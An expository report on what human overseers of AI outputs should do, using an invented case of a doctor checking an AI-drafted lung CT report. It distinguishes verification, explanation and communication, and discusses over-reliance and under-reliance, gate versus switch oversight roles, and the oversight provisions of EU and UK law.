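# Specifying the task of a human overseer of AI outputs: verification, explanation and communication

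## Checking, explaining and communicating as three different tasks

Human oversight of AI means assigning people to monitor an AI system's output and step in when something is wrong. Hospitals, police forces and software companies rely on it as a safeguard, and some laws require it. In daily work, overseers are often told only to "review" the output and have to decide for themselves what that involves. EDPS (2025), from the data-protection authority for EU institutions, lists "human operators know what to do" as one of the wrong assumptions people make about oversight.

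In an invented case, a 58-year-old woman has a chest CT scan because of a lingering cough. An AI system reads the images and drafts a report describing one solid nodule, a small spot on the lung. The nodule is 5 mm across, smooth-edged and low in the right lung. The draft describes it as probably harmless, with no follow-up needed, and appears on a doctor's screen with a request to review it and a button to approve it. *Navigating pulmonary nodules* (2026), a clinical review for family doctors, reports that about a quarter of chest CT scans show at least one nodule and that roughly 5% of these nodules turn out to be cancer.

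The doctor could reasonably interpret the request in three ways. She might open the images and check whether the nodule is there and as small as described in the draft. She might prepare to explain why the hospital recommends no further scans, in case the patient's family doctor or a complaints officer asks. Or she might think about the patient, who will read the word "nodule" and want to know what to do about it. These are different tasks, which the rest of the discussion calls verification, explanation and communication.

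| | Verification | Explanation | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the draft right? | Why did the hospital decide this? | What does the result mean for me, and what do I do now? |
| Audience | The doctor herself, and everyone who relies on her signature | Anyone with a claim to a reason: the patient, the family doctor, a complaints officer | The patient |
| Evidence needed | The images, earlier scans, the patient's history, the follow-up guideline | A record of what led to the decision, including the part the AI draft played | What the patient already knows, and some sign of what she has understood |
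| Standard of success | The doctor corrects wrong drafts and leaves right ones alone | The reasons are true, and specific enough to dispute | The patient can say what the result means and can act on it |
| Typical error | Approving a draft because it reads well, or overlooking what it omits | Supplying a plausible reason afterwards | Sending accurate words that the patient cannot use |

The overseer's task can also be divided in other ways. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article for general readers, discusses whether overseers should concentrate on detecting errors and biases, on transparency, or on contestability, meaning a person's ability to challenge a decision. Verification helps detect errors, and explanation supports both transparency and contestability. The list omits communication, such as telling a patient what to do next, although in a hospital that is the part of the work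 the patient sees.

### What each task demands

Verification means establishing whether an output is correct by comparing it with something other than the output. The claims in the short draft report need different comparisons. The doctor can check the nodule's existence and size against the images. "Probably harmless" depends on the nodule's shape and density, and on whether it has grown since any earlier scan. "No follow-up" also depends on the patient. According to the guidance in *Navigating pulmonary nodules*, a solid nodule under 6 mm needs no surveillance when neither the image nor the patient's history shows a risk factor, but a patient with a history of smoking or a family history of lung cancer needs another scan at 12 months. If the woman smoked for thirty years, the recommendation is wrong even if every statement about the image is correct, and the doctor has to check the patient's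 file to find the error because the scan doesn't show her smoking history.

A doctor checking an AI draft also has to look for what it leaves out. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes generated by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. The paper also warns that omissions may be especially hard to catch, because the reader must notice that something is missing instead of correcting a sentence. If the draft mentions one nodule, a doctor who confirms it still has to check the scan for a second.

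*Don't Trust. Verify* (Rochia, 2026), written for compliance professionals, similarly distinguishes reviewing whether an output looks acceptable from verifying it by examining the inputs, assumptions and reasoning behind it. It is an opinion piece by a company founder and offers no data, but its point about plausibility is a good one, because a reader under time pressure mostly checks whether an answer fits what she already believes. Its definition of verification is harder to accept in full. AI systems seldom expose their reasoning in a form anyone can inspect, as Rochia concedes, and a traceable process can still produce a wrong answer. Whether a reported nodule is on the image does not depend on how the system produced the report.

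The draft is right or wrong depending on the ground truth, the actual state of affairs that the output is about. In the scan case, doctors learn the ground truth late. A solid nodule that stays stable for 18 to 24 months is likely benign, and doctors who can't wait that long usually need a tissue sample to settle the matter. The doctor who signs today has neither the follow-up nor the sample, so she compares the draft with stand-ins such as the images, a colleague's reading or the guideline. These stand-ins can also be misleading. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI assurance in public services, counts a model's answer as correct when it matches the label that human coders chose, but cautions that those labels are judgements and may sometimes be wrong. A claim that somebody "verified" an output therefore means little unless the reader knows what they compared it with.

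The human task of explanation is to give the true reasons for a decision that an AI output influenced. A doctor might tell a patient, "The nodule is under 6 mm and you have no risk factors, so the guideline calls for no further scan." This is a good explanation if she checked the nodule's size and the patient's risk factors and acted on them. If she pressed approve after ten seconds, her statement may still be sound medicine, but it is a false account of why the hospital decided as it did. Rochia describes the same problem in an office, where staff approve an AI-written summary of a regulation, the organisation acts on it, and weeks later somebody asks it to justify the interpretation. The approval does not help the organisation do this if nobody can trace the interpretation back to inputs and assumptions.

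Many AI systems also generate a machine explanation of their output, such as a highlighted region on the image or a paragraph of reasons. This may help the doctor decide where to look, but it describes how the system supposedly reached its answer, not the hospital's reasons for acting on that answer.

Communication means conveying a result so that its recipient understands it and can act on it. Medicine has long treated this as part of getting a diagnosis right. In *Diagnostic Communication and the Care That Follows*, Xanthos (2026) notes that the US National Academies' definition of diagnostic error includes failure to communicate the explanation to the patient. He also distinguishes between understanding, relief and follow-up care. A patient may understand her result and remain worried, or feel relieved because she has misunderstood it, and in either case her next scan may not have taken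 place.

### How the tasks come apart

Evidence from real patients and from experiments with doctors suggests that success at checking, explaining or communicating does not bring success at the other two. Using the single word "review" for all three can therefore do harm.

Sullivan, Golden and colleagues (2015), in *‘I still don’t know diddly’*, interviewed 17 US veterans whose scans had turned up lung nodules by chance, and interviewed six of them again a year later. All of them had received their follow-up results by telephone or letter. The letters often contained phrases pasted from the radiology report, and most recipients found them confusing. When clinicians did not mention a follow-up plan, patients assumed there was none. The group was small and consisted mostly of older white men, and none of them missed an imaging appointment, though being in the study may have contributed to that.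 No AI system was involved. Still, the problem was in what patients were told, and nothing in the interviews suggests that the radiology findings were wrong.

The same applies to the woman with the smoking history. The doctor reads the file, strikes out "no follow-up" and orders a scan in 12 months. A clerk then sends her a letter that quotes the finding but leaves out the plan. She concludes that nothing further will happen, which is what the uncorrected draft would have told her. The doctor's verification was sound, but it has achieved nothing unless someone else reminds the patient of the scan.

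*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that includes the opposite case, a wrong answer with persuasive support. Forty-six dermatology physicians answered clinical questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could change their own. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases, however, the physician had started out right and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no supporting citation, but in only 8 of the 23 where a citation seemed to support the wrong answer.

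The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the support at random. Physicians who already leaned towards the AI's answer may have been readier to see support in its sources. Even so, the result casts doubt on the idea that attaching evidence to an output is enough to ensure that people check it well. The physicians read the sources and were asked to judge support separately from correctness, but many still gave up a right answer when the wrong one seemed well supported.

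Doing one task well can make failure at another more harmful. If a letter wrongly tells the former smoker that she needs no more scans, but is clear, warm and well organised, it succeeds as communication because she understands it and acts on it, whereas a muddled letter might have sent her back to her doctor with questions.

### Who oversees, who operates and who may decide

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate effort by one or more people to reduce risk by monitoring an AI system and intervening when professional judgement, set criteria or the law call for it. The framework separates the people who do a task with the system from those who monitor how the task is going. In this report, an operator does the work together with the AI system, and an overseer is assigned to monitor the system's outputs and intervene. The affected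 person is the one the output concerns, who in this case is the patient and in others may be an applicant, a client or a defendant.

One person can hold several of these roles. The doctor is an operator when she uses the draft to produce a report, and an overseer when she overrides it or reports a pattern of mistakes. In a larger department, different people may hold the roles. Gaube and colleagues sketch a hospital where front-line radiologists use a tool that flags bleeding on head scans, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer watches for a decline in the tool's performance. Adding people does not by itself make clear who does what. When the same researchers applied their template to a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that neither would take clear responsibility.

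The authority to decide is also separate from verification, explanation and communication. A doctor may establish that "no follow-up" is wrong but have no permission to change the report. She may be able to explain a policy she cannot change, or tell a patient about a decision a committee made. Gaube and colleagues list authority among the conditions for intervening, along with skill, willingness and a correct understanding of the situation. A software workflow can likewise include a person who "has no authority to stop it" (*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, 2026), or one who sees too little or arrives too late. According to the In-Mind article, a patient may believe that a doctor's involvement gives her someone to appeal to, even when the doctor cannot change anything.

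Authority can also belong to someone who did not do the first check. In the workflow tested in *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, junior radiologists modified AI-drafted reports as they saw fit, and a senior radiologist revised and finalised them. This is sensible, but it works as a double check only if the senior radiologist knows whether the junior compared the draft with the image or only edited its wording.

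### Two ways to rely on an AI system badly

An overseer who verifies outputs can make two kinds of error. One is over-reliance, which means accepting outputs that are wrong. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without asking whether it fits the patient's symptoms. Approving "no follow-up" for the former smoker would also be over-reliance. The other error is under-reliance, which means rejecting or changing outputs that are right. If the patient had no risk factors and the nodule was harmless, overriding the correct draft to send her for a biopsy would be under-reliance, and would put her through an unnecessary procedure and weeks of worry.

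Rejecting good AI advice may be as common as accepting bad advice, though public discussion dwells on the latter. *Calibrating Reliance*, an experiment with over 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, found that appropriate reliance stayed well below 50% and that the more frequent problem was disuse, or failing to use advice that would have helped. Chanda and colleagues found similar rates of the two failures. Physicians who were wrong adopted the AI's correct answer 64.3% of the time, and physicians who were right resisted its incorrect answer 64.6% of the time. Telling a doctor to "be sceptical of the AI" would make her less likely to accept bad advice but more likely to reject good advice. She needs a way to tell which drafts deserve scepticism, which depends on what she can compare them with.

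### Why the distinction matters more now

AI systems used to give the people working with them a small output, such as a risk score or a mark on an image. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, argues that this made oversight workable because the system did a narrow task with known accuracy and the person only had to judge whether the result made sense in a wider context. A general-purpose system that writes the whole analysis takes over the person's own reasoning, so finding an error can mean doing the analysis again. The argument does not apply to every output, because some claims are much easier to check than to produce. For example, a doctor needs less effort to look at a marked spot on a scan than to search the lungs from scratch. The argument holds better for omissions and for judgements such as "no follow-up", where the doctor has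 to put the case together again to test the conclusion.

Drafting of this kind is already routine in some places. Knowable Magazine reports that about three-quarters of the 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration as of early 2026 were for radiology, and that some of them draft reports. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* describes an institution where radiologists read 11,980 X-ray studies with a draft that the model produced in a median of three seconds, and they finished their documentation faster. Because such drafts can be good, it is less obvious what the reviewer should do. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* cites a large chest X-ray study in which readers found AI reports acceptable in 70.5% of their evaluations and radiologists' reports in 73.3%.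 They noted missed findings at similar rates, 18.5% and 17.8% respectively. A doctor has no reason to expect the faulty drafts to look different from the others.

Some AI systems, called agents, now carry out a series of steps by themselves instead of only drafting text. An agent could close the woman's referral, send her the letter and remove her from the recall list before a doctor opens the scan. Communication would then come before verification, and the doctor would be checking a chain of actions instead of a paragraph. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested an interface for checking an agent's work that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who used it found errors faster and felt more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Little is known about how people oversee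 agents outside the laboratory, because most experiments have used artificial verification tasks, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), and researchers have only begun to observe what users do in their own work.

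## Why a human is required, and what the law leaves undefined

Rules that put a person alongside an AI system are common. By 2022, Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, had found more than forty such government policies. But in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price write that policymakers rarely say what they want the person to do. They list nine purposes that a "human in the loop", a person involved in a particular algorithmic decision, might serve. The purposes differ in whether they require verification, explanation or communication, and a few require none of these tasks.

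### What the person might be there for

Most people who ask for a human probably want errors corrected, which requires verification. Crootof and colleagues divide correction into three kinds, and each needs its own comparison. The doctor can catch a plain factual error by comparing the CT draft with the scan. She needs to know something about the patient to catch a result that is reasonable in general but wrong for that patient. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a program that estimates a treatment's risk assuming blood transfusions are available, which fails for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them. The smoking history missing from the CT draft is a similar problem. Bias, the third kind, is much harder to correct from a single case. Facial recognition makes more errors on Black women than on white men, but an officer looking at one match cannot see that pattern. Somebody has to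 compare results across many cases to find it.

A person may also be there to take over when the system breaks down, as a pilot does when an autopilot fails. This "resilience" role also starts with verification, although the pilot checks the state of the whole system more than any one output.

Justificatory roles require the human to explain the decision. People accept a decision more readily, or can dispute it more effectively, when someone gives them reasons, and many AI systems cannot give satisfactory ones. Crootof and colleagues warn that unless the human understands the basis of the system's recommendation, her explanation is little more than a rationalisation after the event. This warning applies to the doctor who approves a draft after ten seconds.

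The dignitary role is harder to match to the three tasks. On one view, a machine that makes an important decision about a person treats her as an object, and a human's presence is enough to correct this, so the human need not perform any of the tasks. Crootof and colleagues find a weaker version more palatable, in which the human protects dignity by acting, for example by considering the person's circumstances or letting her contest the result. That involves verification and explanation, and also communication, because she cannot contest a result she has not understood.

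Accountability roles exist so that somebody answers for the outcome. The person in such a role has to explain the output, but holding her responsible is fair only if she could also have verified it. Crootof and colleagues say that a human may legitimately bear responsibility if she has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Without these she is what M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for events she could not affect. Elish's related term, "moral crumple zone", describes a person who takes the blame for a failure and so protects the technology and the people who built or bought it.

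In an interface role, the human helps others deal with the system, and the task is communication. A doctor may deliver a result produced entirely by an algorithm, and a tax adviser may type a client's answers into a program and explain the results in plain terms. Crootof and colleagues treat this as an edge case, because the person may only appear to take part in the decision. Even so, a patient who hears the result from a doctor will reasonably assume that the doctor checked it.

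The other three purposes need no particular task. A friction role slows a process down, a "warm body" role preserves somebody's job, and a stand-in role shows that the organisation has done something about the risks of automation. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are currently stand-ins.

The powers a human overseer needs depend on her purpose. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who justifies decisions needs insight into how the system reached them, but not necessarily the power to alter them. Someone who is there to absorb liability needs only to be present. A hospital that tells a doctor to "review" drafts has therefore not settled what access, authority or time she should have. Organisations also do not always state their purposes honestly. Professionals who want to protect their jobs have a reason to describe themselves as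 catching errors, and Crootof and colleagues point out that this can prevent other remedies, such as requiring a more accurate system.

### Why the strengths do not simply add up

Engineers have long listed what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". Crootof and colleagues use the initials to name the MABA-MABA trap, which policymakers fall into when they add a person to an algorithm and expect to get the strengths of both. They see that algorithms are fast and consistent but handle unusual cases poorly, while people are slow and inconsistent but good with context.

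Pairing a person with a machine may combine their weaknesses instead of their strengths. The person's slowness can cancel the machine's speed, her biases can undo its consistency, and its pace can leave her no time to consider the context she was there to supply. Automation also changes the person's job from doing the work to watching for rare failures. People do this badly over long periods, and their own skill at the work fades for lack of practice.

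Distrusting a machine is not enough to oversee it well. The captain of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* had learned that its new navigation system was prone to errors, so he often ran it in manual mode. He did not know that this switched off safeguards and allowed steering control to pass between stations unnoticed. In 2017 the ship collided with another vessel and ten sailors died. The captain had good reason to distrust the system, but neither he nor his crew understood how the ship behaved in manual mode.

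Adding a person may still help. Crootof and colleagues describe MIDAS, a system that Michigan used to detect unemployment benefit fraud. Without human involvement, it accused people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that were often unmonitored, and began taking money from wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93% of these automated findings were wrong, compared with 44% of the findings in cases a human had reviewed. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, so the gap does not measure what the reviewers contributed. But if the state had compared human review only with full automation, it could have called the review a success despite its 44% error rate.

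### Gates, switches and overseers

Lawyers and engineers also disagree about what it means for a person to be "in" or "on" the loop. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose settling this by asking what would happen if the person did nothing. A human is *in* the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without her contribution, and *on* the loop if the process produces decisions by default but she can prevent, change or override them. They compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch.

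A doctor who must press "approve" before any report leaves the hospital is a gate. If she falls behind, reports are delayed. Suppose the hospital changes the software so that each draft goes out after an hour unless somebody stops it. She has the same screen, scans and training, but she is now a switch, and if she falls behind, drafts go out unread.

A switch can also operate at different times. Baum and Laux distinguish between a person who watches in real time, one who reviews logs daily or weekly, and one who sets limits on the system in advance and revises them after seeing how it behaves. Only the first can stop the report about to go to this patient. The second may find that the system often ignores smoking histories and have it corrected, which helps later patients. For systems that act faster than anyone can follow, Baum and Laux think limits set in advance may be the only workable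 option.

Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor the process consciously and intervene where necessary, and who is in a position to do so, in order to reduce the risks from AI substantially. Someone who has to click "approve" on every case but does so without judgement is in the loop but is not an overseer. This distinction is useful because some organisations count clicks as oversight. The definition depends heavily on the word "substantially", which Baum and Laux admit is hard to apply when nobody has established what would be safe enough.

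Their further claim that oversight always belongs to the switch is questionable. A doctor who opens the scan, reads the file and refuses to approve a wrong draft is monitoring outputs and intervening, whether or not the software would have proceeded without her. Baum and Laux can reply that she is then doing two jobs, running the process and overseeing it, and that the distinction is still useful because the jobs conflict.

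The doctor's roles as gate and overseer conflict. As a gate, she is part of the process that produces reports. She is expected to keep them moving, and she becomes familiar with the system and perhaps comfortable with it. As an overseer, she has to ask whether that process is producing bad reports, including ones she approved. Baum and Laux give a related example of a clinician who works for a long time with an early-warning system in intensive care. She gradually learns to see danger in patients the way the system does, and this persists even when she overrides it. Her judgement then becomes a less independent check on the system's output.

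If a hospital cannot afford a second person for every draft, Baum and Laux suggest dividing oversight into layers. The doctor handles individual reports, someone independent of her looks at patterns across many reports, and someone in a third role checks compliance with the rules. They also recommend software that shows the doctor where her judgement differs from an independent benchmark. They claim only that these measures can reduce the conflict.

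### What European law asks for

Two EU laws matter most here. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

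The AI Act takes a different approach for the systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14, as currently worded on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers, the organisations that use the systems, must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

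Baum and Laux read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring a gate, meaning that a person takes part in the decision, and Article 14 of the AI Act as requiring a switch, meaning that a person can oversee the system effectively. On that reading, a good switch may protect people better than a gate where the person takes part in name only. The contrast is helpful but too simple, because Article 14 itself requires a gate for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, though this rule may not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum where it is disproportionate under national or EU law. Article 14 also refers to systems that give recommendations "for decisions to be taken by natural persons", which describes a person in the loop.

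It can also be unclear where the decision happens. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. A check by the bank clerk who handles the loan application afterwards may then come at the wrong point in the process.

The table sets out what the two laws tell an overseer about her task.

| What she needs to know | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | GDPR, Article 22 |
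|---|---|---|
| Which outputs to check | No general rule; each match, for remote biometric identification | A person must take part in significant decisions, unless an exception applies |
| What to compare them with | No rule | No rule |
| What standard to meet | "Prevent or minimise" risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, with no threshold | No rule |
| How much time she has | No rule | No rule |
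| What she may do | Disregard, override or reverse an output; interrupt the system | "Human intervention", without a definition |
| What preparation she gets | Competence, training and support; an understanding of the system's limits and of automation bias | No rule |
| What to tell the affected person | For many systems, the deployer must say that it uses AI in decisions about her | No rule on how to convey the result |

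The AI Act describes the overseer in more detail than her task. For the CT draft, the doctor must understand what the system does well and badly, interpret its output correctly and be free to reject it. But Articles 14 and 26 do not settle whether she must open the images, read the patient's file or search the scan for a second nodule, and they do not obviously forbid a hospital from giving her thirty seconds for each report. They do not mention explaining the hospital's decision or making sure the patient understands it, although other provisions create duties to give reasons.

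The requirement that providers enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias also looks weaker than it sounds. Wisconsin's Supreme Court tried something similar when it ordered that judges who see a computer-generated risk score also see a warning about its limitations. Crootof and colleagues cite an experiment by Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača that found such warnings had limited effects.

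The freedom to override may likewise be only formal. Many US states require doctors to consult an algorithm that scores patients' risk of opioid misuse. The company behind it insists that the score does not replace the doctor's judgement, but Crootof and colleagues note that a doctor who overrules a high score still risks prosecution for overprescribing. An overseer in the EU could have the authority that Article 26 requires and still have good reason not to use it.

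There is a reasonable case for leaving all this open, because the same articles cover credit scoring, recruitment and medical devices, and one fixed review time would not suit them all. Article 14 requires measures that suit the risk and the context, and Article 26 lets deployers organise their own resources. The missing detail becomes a problem if nobody below the level of the law supplies it. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article for privacy professionals, says that companies asked to show compliance with the duty to assign oversight tend to point to an organisational chart. It gives no figures, but the claim is plausible because a chart does show who the overseer is.

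### Later deadlines and missing standards

Organisations now have longer to work out the details. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from August 2026. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as ranking job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, the new date is 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, including many medical devices, it is 2 August 2028. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14, so the oversight duty is no more specific than before. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, has applied since 2018.

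Technical standards were supposed to supply most of the details. In a February 2026 podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute, Johann Laux said the missing standards had caused the delay. He said the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) was writing a standard on human oversight but was not close to finishing it. On the same podcast, Ali Shah of the consulting firm Accenture said the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were also working on standards that organisations could apply in practice.

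Even a finished standard could repeat the problem, depending on what it requires companies to measure. Laux imagined a company that hands its overseer two sheets of paper saying that bias and errors are bad, then ticks a box because it has instructed her. He argued that the company would have to test whether she acts on the instructions as intended to know whether they work. He conceded that checklists are quicker and cheaper than testing, and easier to apply across a large organisation. If the standards bodies choose checklists, companies will be able to comply without learning whether anyone catches errors.

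The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new provisions. Under these, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. The Act also allows organisations to automate more decisions, provided they inform the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Restrictions remain tighter for sensitive data such as health records.

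The word "meaningful" improves on Article 22 because it gives a claimant grounds to argue that clicking to approve an output without reviewing it does not count. It still does not specify what the human should have compared the output with or how long she should have spent. Ministers can add detail through regulations.

### Whether oversight rules can do harm

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green argues that rules like these can make things worse. He catalogues how human overseers fail. As Crootof and colleagues summarise these failures, people approve outputs without examining them, defer to machines, lose their skills and follow or reject algorithmic advice in biased ways. It is also somewhat circular to ask people to supervise a system that was bought because it was supposed to do better than people. Green concludes that oversight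 requirements often "legitimize" the government's use of faulty and controversial algorithms without fixing their basic flaws. An agency can answer a critic by pointing to the official who signs off each decision, even though she cannot do what the rule expects of her.

Some evidence supports the first half of this mechanism, the reassurance. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Ezra Waldman in which people saw a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved in it. In the podcast, Laux said that people tend to trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop, and that this trust is misplaced if the human is ineffective. Studies of public trust cannot show how often agencies adopt a bad system *because* they can promise oversight.

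The reply is that people fail at oversight under particular conditions, and that institutions can change those conditions. Crootof and colleagues take US railway regulation as a model. Designers of train control systems must allow for an operator's imperfect memory and limited ability to process information. They must keep her actively involved for at least thirty minutes at a time, warn her before she needs to act, and tell her what the automation is doing and why. The rules also limit displays to seven colours. These requirements are based on what a tired and distractible person can manage, whereas the AI Act mostly describes what the overseer should be able to do.

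Crootof and colleagues similarly complained that the 2021 draft of the AI Act left nobody responsible for how the human and the machine worked together, because it did not require organisations using a system to train their overseers or give them authority. The final Act meets part of this objection, since Article 26 requires training, authority and support. However, the Act contains nothing comparable to the railway rules on workload or attention.

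Green and his critics both want institutions to take over much of the burden that current policies place on individuals. They differ more on what should happen until then. If oversight is likely to fail until an institution has built the right conditions, an agency should have to show that its overseers can do the job before it relies on them. Defenders of existing rules would let the agency deploy the system and improve the oversight as it goes. MIDAS supports caution, since the people it wrongly accused were harmed while the state worked out what its reviewers were supposed to do.

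Crootof and colleagues acknowledge that the railway comparison has a limit. A regulator can count train crashes, but it is much harder to tell whether an overseer has protected somebody's dignity or treated job applicants fairly, partly because people disagree about what fairness requires. The hospital can eventually find out whether the doctor was right about a lung nodule, while a recruiter who rejects a candidate on an AI system's advice may never learn how that candidate would have done in the job.

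## Verification: how a person checks an AI output

The AI Act gives an overseer the power to reject an output but does not specify what she should compare it with, and that choice largely determines which errors she can find. Verification takes five steps. The overseer picks out the claims in the output, chooses something to compare each claim with, makes the comparison, judges whether any difference counts as an error, and acts on her judgement.

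### From a draft to a decision

The CT draft in the invented case is a few sentences long but contains at least five claims, from the nodule's existence to the advice on follow-up. It also implies, without stating, that the scan shows nothing else of concern. A doctor who checks the draft sentence by sentence will miss this claim, so she first has to ask what a complete report would contain.

After choosing and making her comparisons, she has to decide which differences matter. Suppose she measures the nodule herself and gets 5.5 mm. The draft is off by half a millimetre, but the guideline gives the same advice for both sizes. If she gets 6.5 mm, the advice for nodules under 6 mm no longer applies and the draft is wrong in a way that could affect the patient. She needs a standard to call a difference an error, and in this case it is the 6 mm threshold.

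Some standards, such as fairness, are harder to agree on. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) count both inaccurate and unfair outputs as errors, and point out that anyone looking for unfairness has to choose a standard of fairness first. A recruiter checking an AI-made shortlist could compare the share of women on it with their share among all applicants or among the qualified ones. The same list might pass one test and fail the other.

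The overseer can act on the judgement by correcting the output, refusing it, asking a colleague or stopping the system. This step can go wrong even when the judgement was sound. For example, a doctor may rightly distrust a measurement but replace it with a worse one.

When an overseer misses an error, the remedy depends on where the process failed. Gaube and colleagues name three conditions for successful monitoring: the relevant information is available, the overseer detects it, and she interprets it correctly. If the doctor approves "no follow-up" for the former smoker, she may have lacked access to the patient's file, overlooked the entry on smoking, or read it without knowing that it changes the guideline's advice. The hospital would need to give her access in the first case, redesign the screen in the second, and train her in the third.

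### Four kinds of check

**Recomputing** means producing the answer again without using the AI's version, then comparing the two. The doctor reads the scan and notes what she sees before she opens the draft, so that her reading is independent of it. Because she searches the whole scan, she may find a second nodule that the draft omits. However, she does all the work she would have done without the AI. If the two answers differ, she knows only that at least one is wrong. They can also agree and both be wrong if they share a source of error, such as a blurred image or an outdated guideline. Asking a second, similar AI system is a weak form of recomputing because the two systems may share sources of error.

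**Tracing** means finding the source of a claim and checking whether the source supports it. This exposes invented facts, misquotations and conclusions that go beyond the evidence. It does not show that the source is right, and because it starts from claims in the output, it cannot reveal what the output leaves out.

An overseer can also trace an output back to its input data. *AI human oversight*, a blog post on designing oversight, describes a doctor who looks up the record behind an AI diagnosis and finds that the system used a blood test from two years ago, although the patient's chart has results from last week. In another example, the doctor typed "persistent cough and fever", but a fault cut off her request and the system received only the cough. Either problem would have been hard to notice from the diagnosis alone. Even with the right data, the system can still get the diagnosis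 wrong, for example by misreading a current blood test.

**Testing against a rule** means checking whether the output breaks a known constraint. A pharmacist compares a dose with the permitted maximum, and an accountant adds up a column. These tests are quick, and software can run many of them on every output. They catch results that are impossible or forbidden, but an output can obey every rule and still be false. "No follow-up" conforms to the guideline for a 5 mm nodule in a patient with no risk factors, so the CT draft passes this test even if the system recorded a patient who smoked for thirty years as a non-smoker.

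**Judging plausibility** means comparing the output with what the overseer knows and expects. It takes seconds and can catch gross errors that no rule covers, such as a chest report filed under a patient who came in for a knee X-ray. An experienced radiologist's sense that something looks odd may rest on thousands of earlier scans. But this check misses errors that look normal, and it makes surprising but true outputs look wrong. Language models make errors harder to spot this way because their text resembles a correct report whether or not it is one. A plausibility check is best used to decide where to spend time on the other checks, and it should not be enough to clear an important claim.

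### When checking is cheaper than solving

If checking took as long as doing the work, there would be little reason to use AI for anything that needs a check. Zhu, Lu and Ding, who work on AI at the Australian research agency CSIRO, base part of their framework for oversight on the "solve-verify asymmetry", their term for the fact that producing an answer and checking it can take very different amounts of effort. For example, a sudoku may take half an hour to solve but only a minute or two to check. They propose designing AI outputs so that people can check and contest them without solving the task again.

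*AI human oversight*, which summarises a 2025 version of their paper, applies the idea at two stages. Before a system goes into use, engineers can sometimes test it so thoroughly that nobody needs to watch each action. For example, they can establish in advance that a factory robot's arm will stay inside its work area. Anatomy and disease vary too much for them to do the same with a diagnostic system, so a doctor has to check individual results once the system is in use. The system should help her, for instance by marking the relevant part of the scan.

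Once a system is running, checking an output can take less effort than producing it, or more. Some answers take a lot of computing to find but very little effort to confirm. In other cases, the system writes a text in seconds and a person spends far longer checking its facts, so verification becomes the bottleneck.

Claims that something is present are usually easier to check than claims that something is absent. A lawyer can quickly confirm a quotation that comes with a page number, but she has to know the whole document to confirm that a summary leaves out nothing important. Better layout makes claims of presence easier to check but helps much less with claims of absence. A judgement such as "probably harmless" can be easy to check if the overseer knows which facts it depends on, and hard if she has to work that out.

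The time needed to check AI outputs limits how much time an organisation can save by using them. If a doctor needs ten minutes to read a scan unaided and eight minutes to check an AI draft properly, the draft saves at most two minutes, and less when she has to correct it. If the hospital plans to save eight minutes per scan, she has only two minutes for the check and must skip most of it.

Zhu and colleagues also argue that an AI system's explanation does not have to describe its internal workings. They think it is enough, and often better, for the explanation to fit external criteria and expert understanding. This is reasonable up to a point, since a doctor cannot inspect billions of numerical settings and would learn little about the patient if she could. But the blog post also calls this property "plausibility", and a wrong answer can come with plausible support, as it did for some of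 the physicians Chanda and colleagues tested. An explanation makes checking easier when it directs the overseer to evidence she can examine herself, such as a place on the scan. Otherwise it mainly gives her more text to judge for plausibility.

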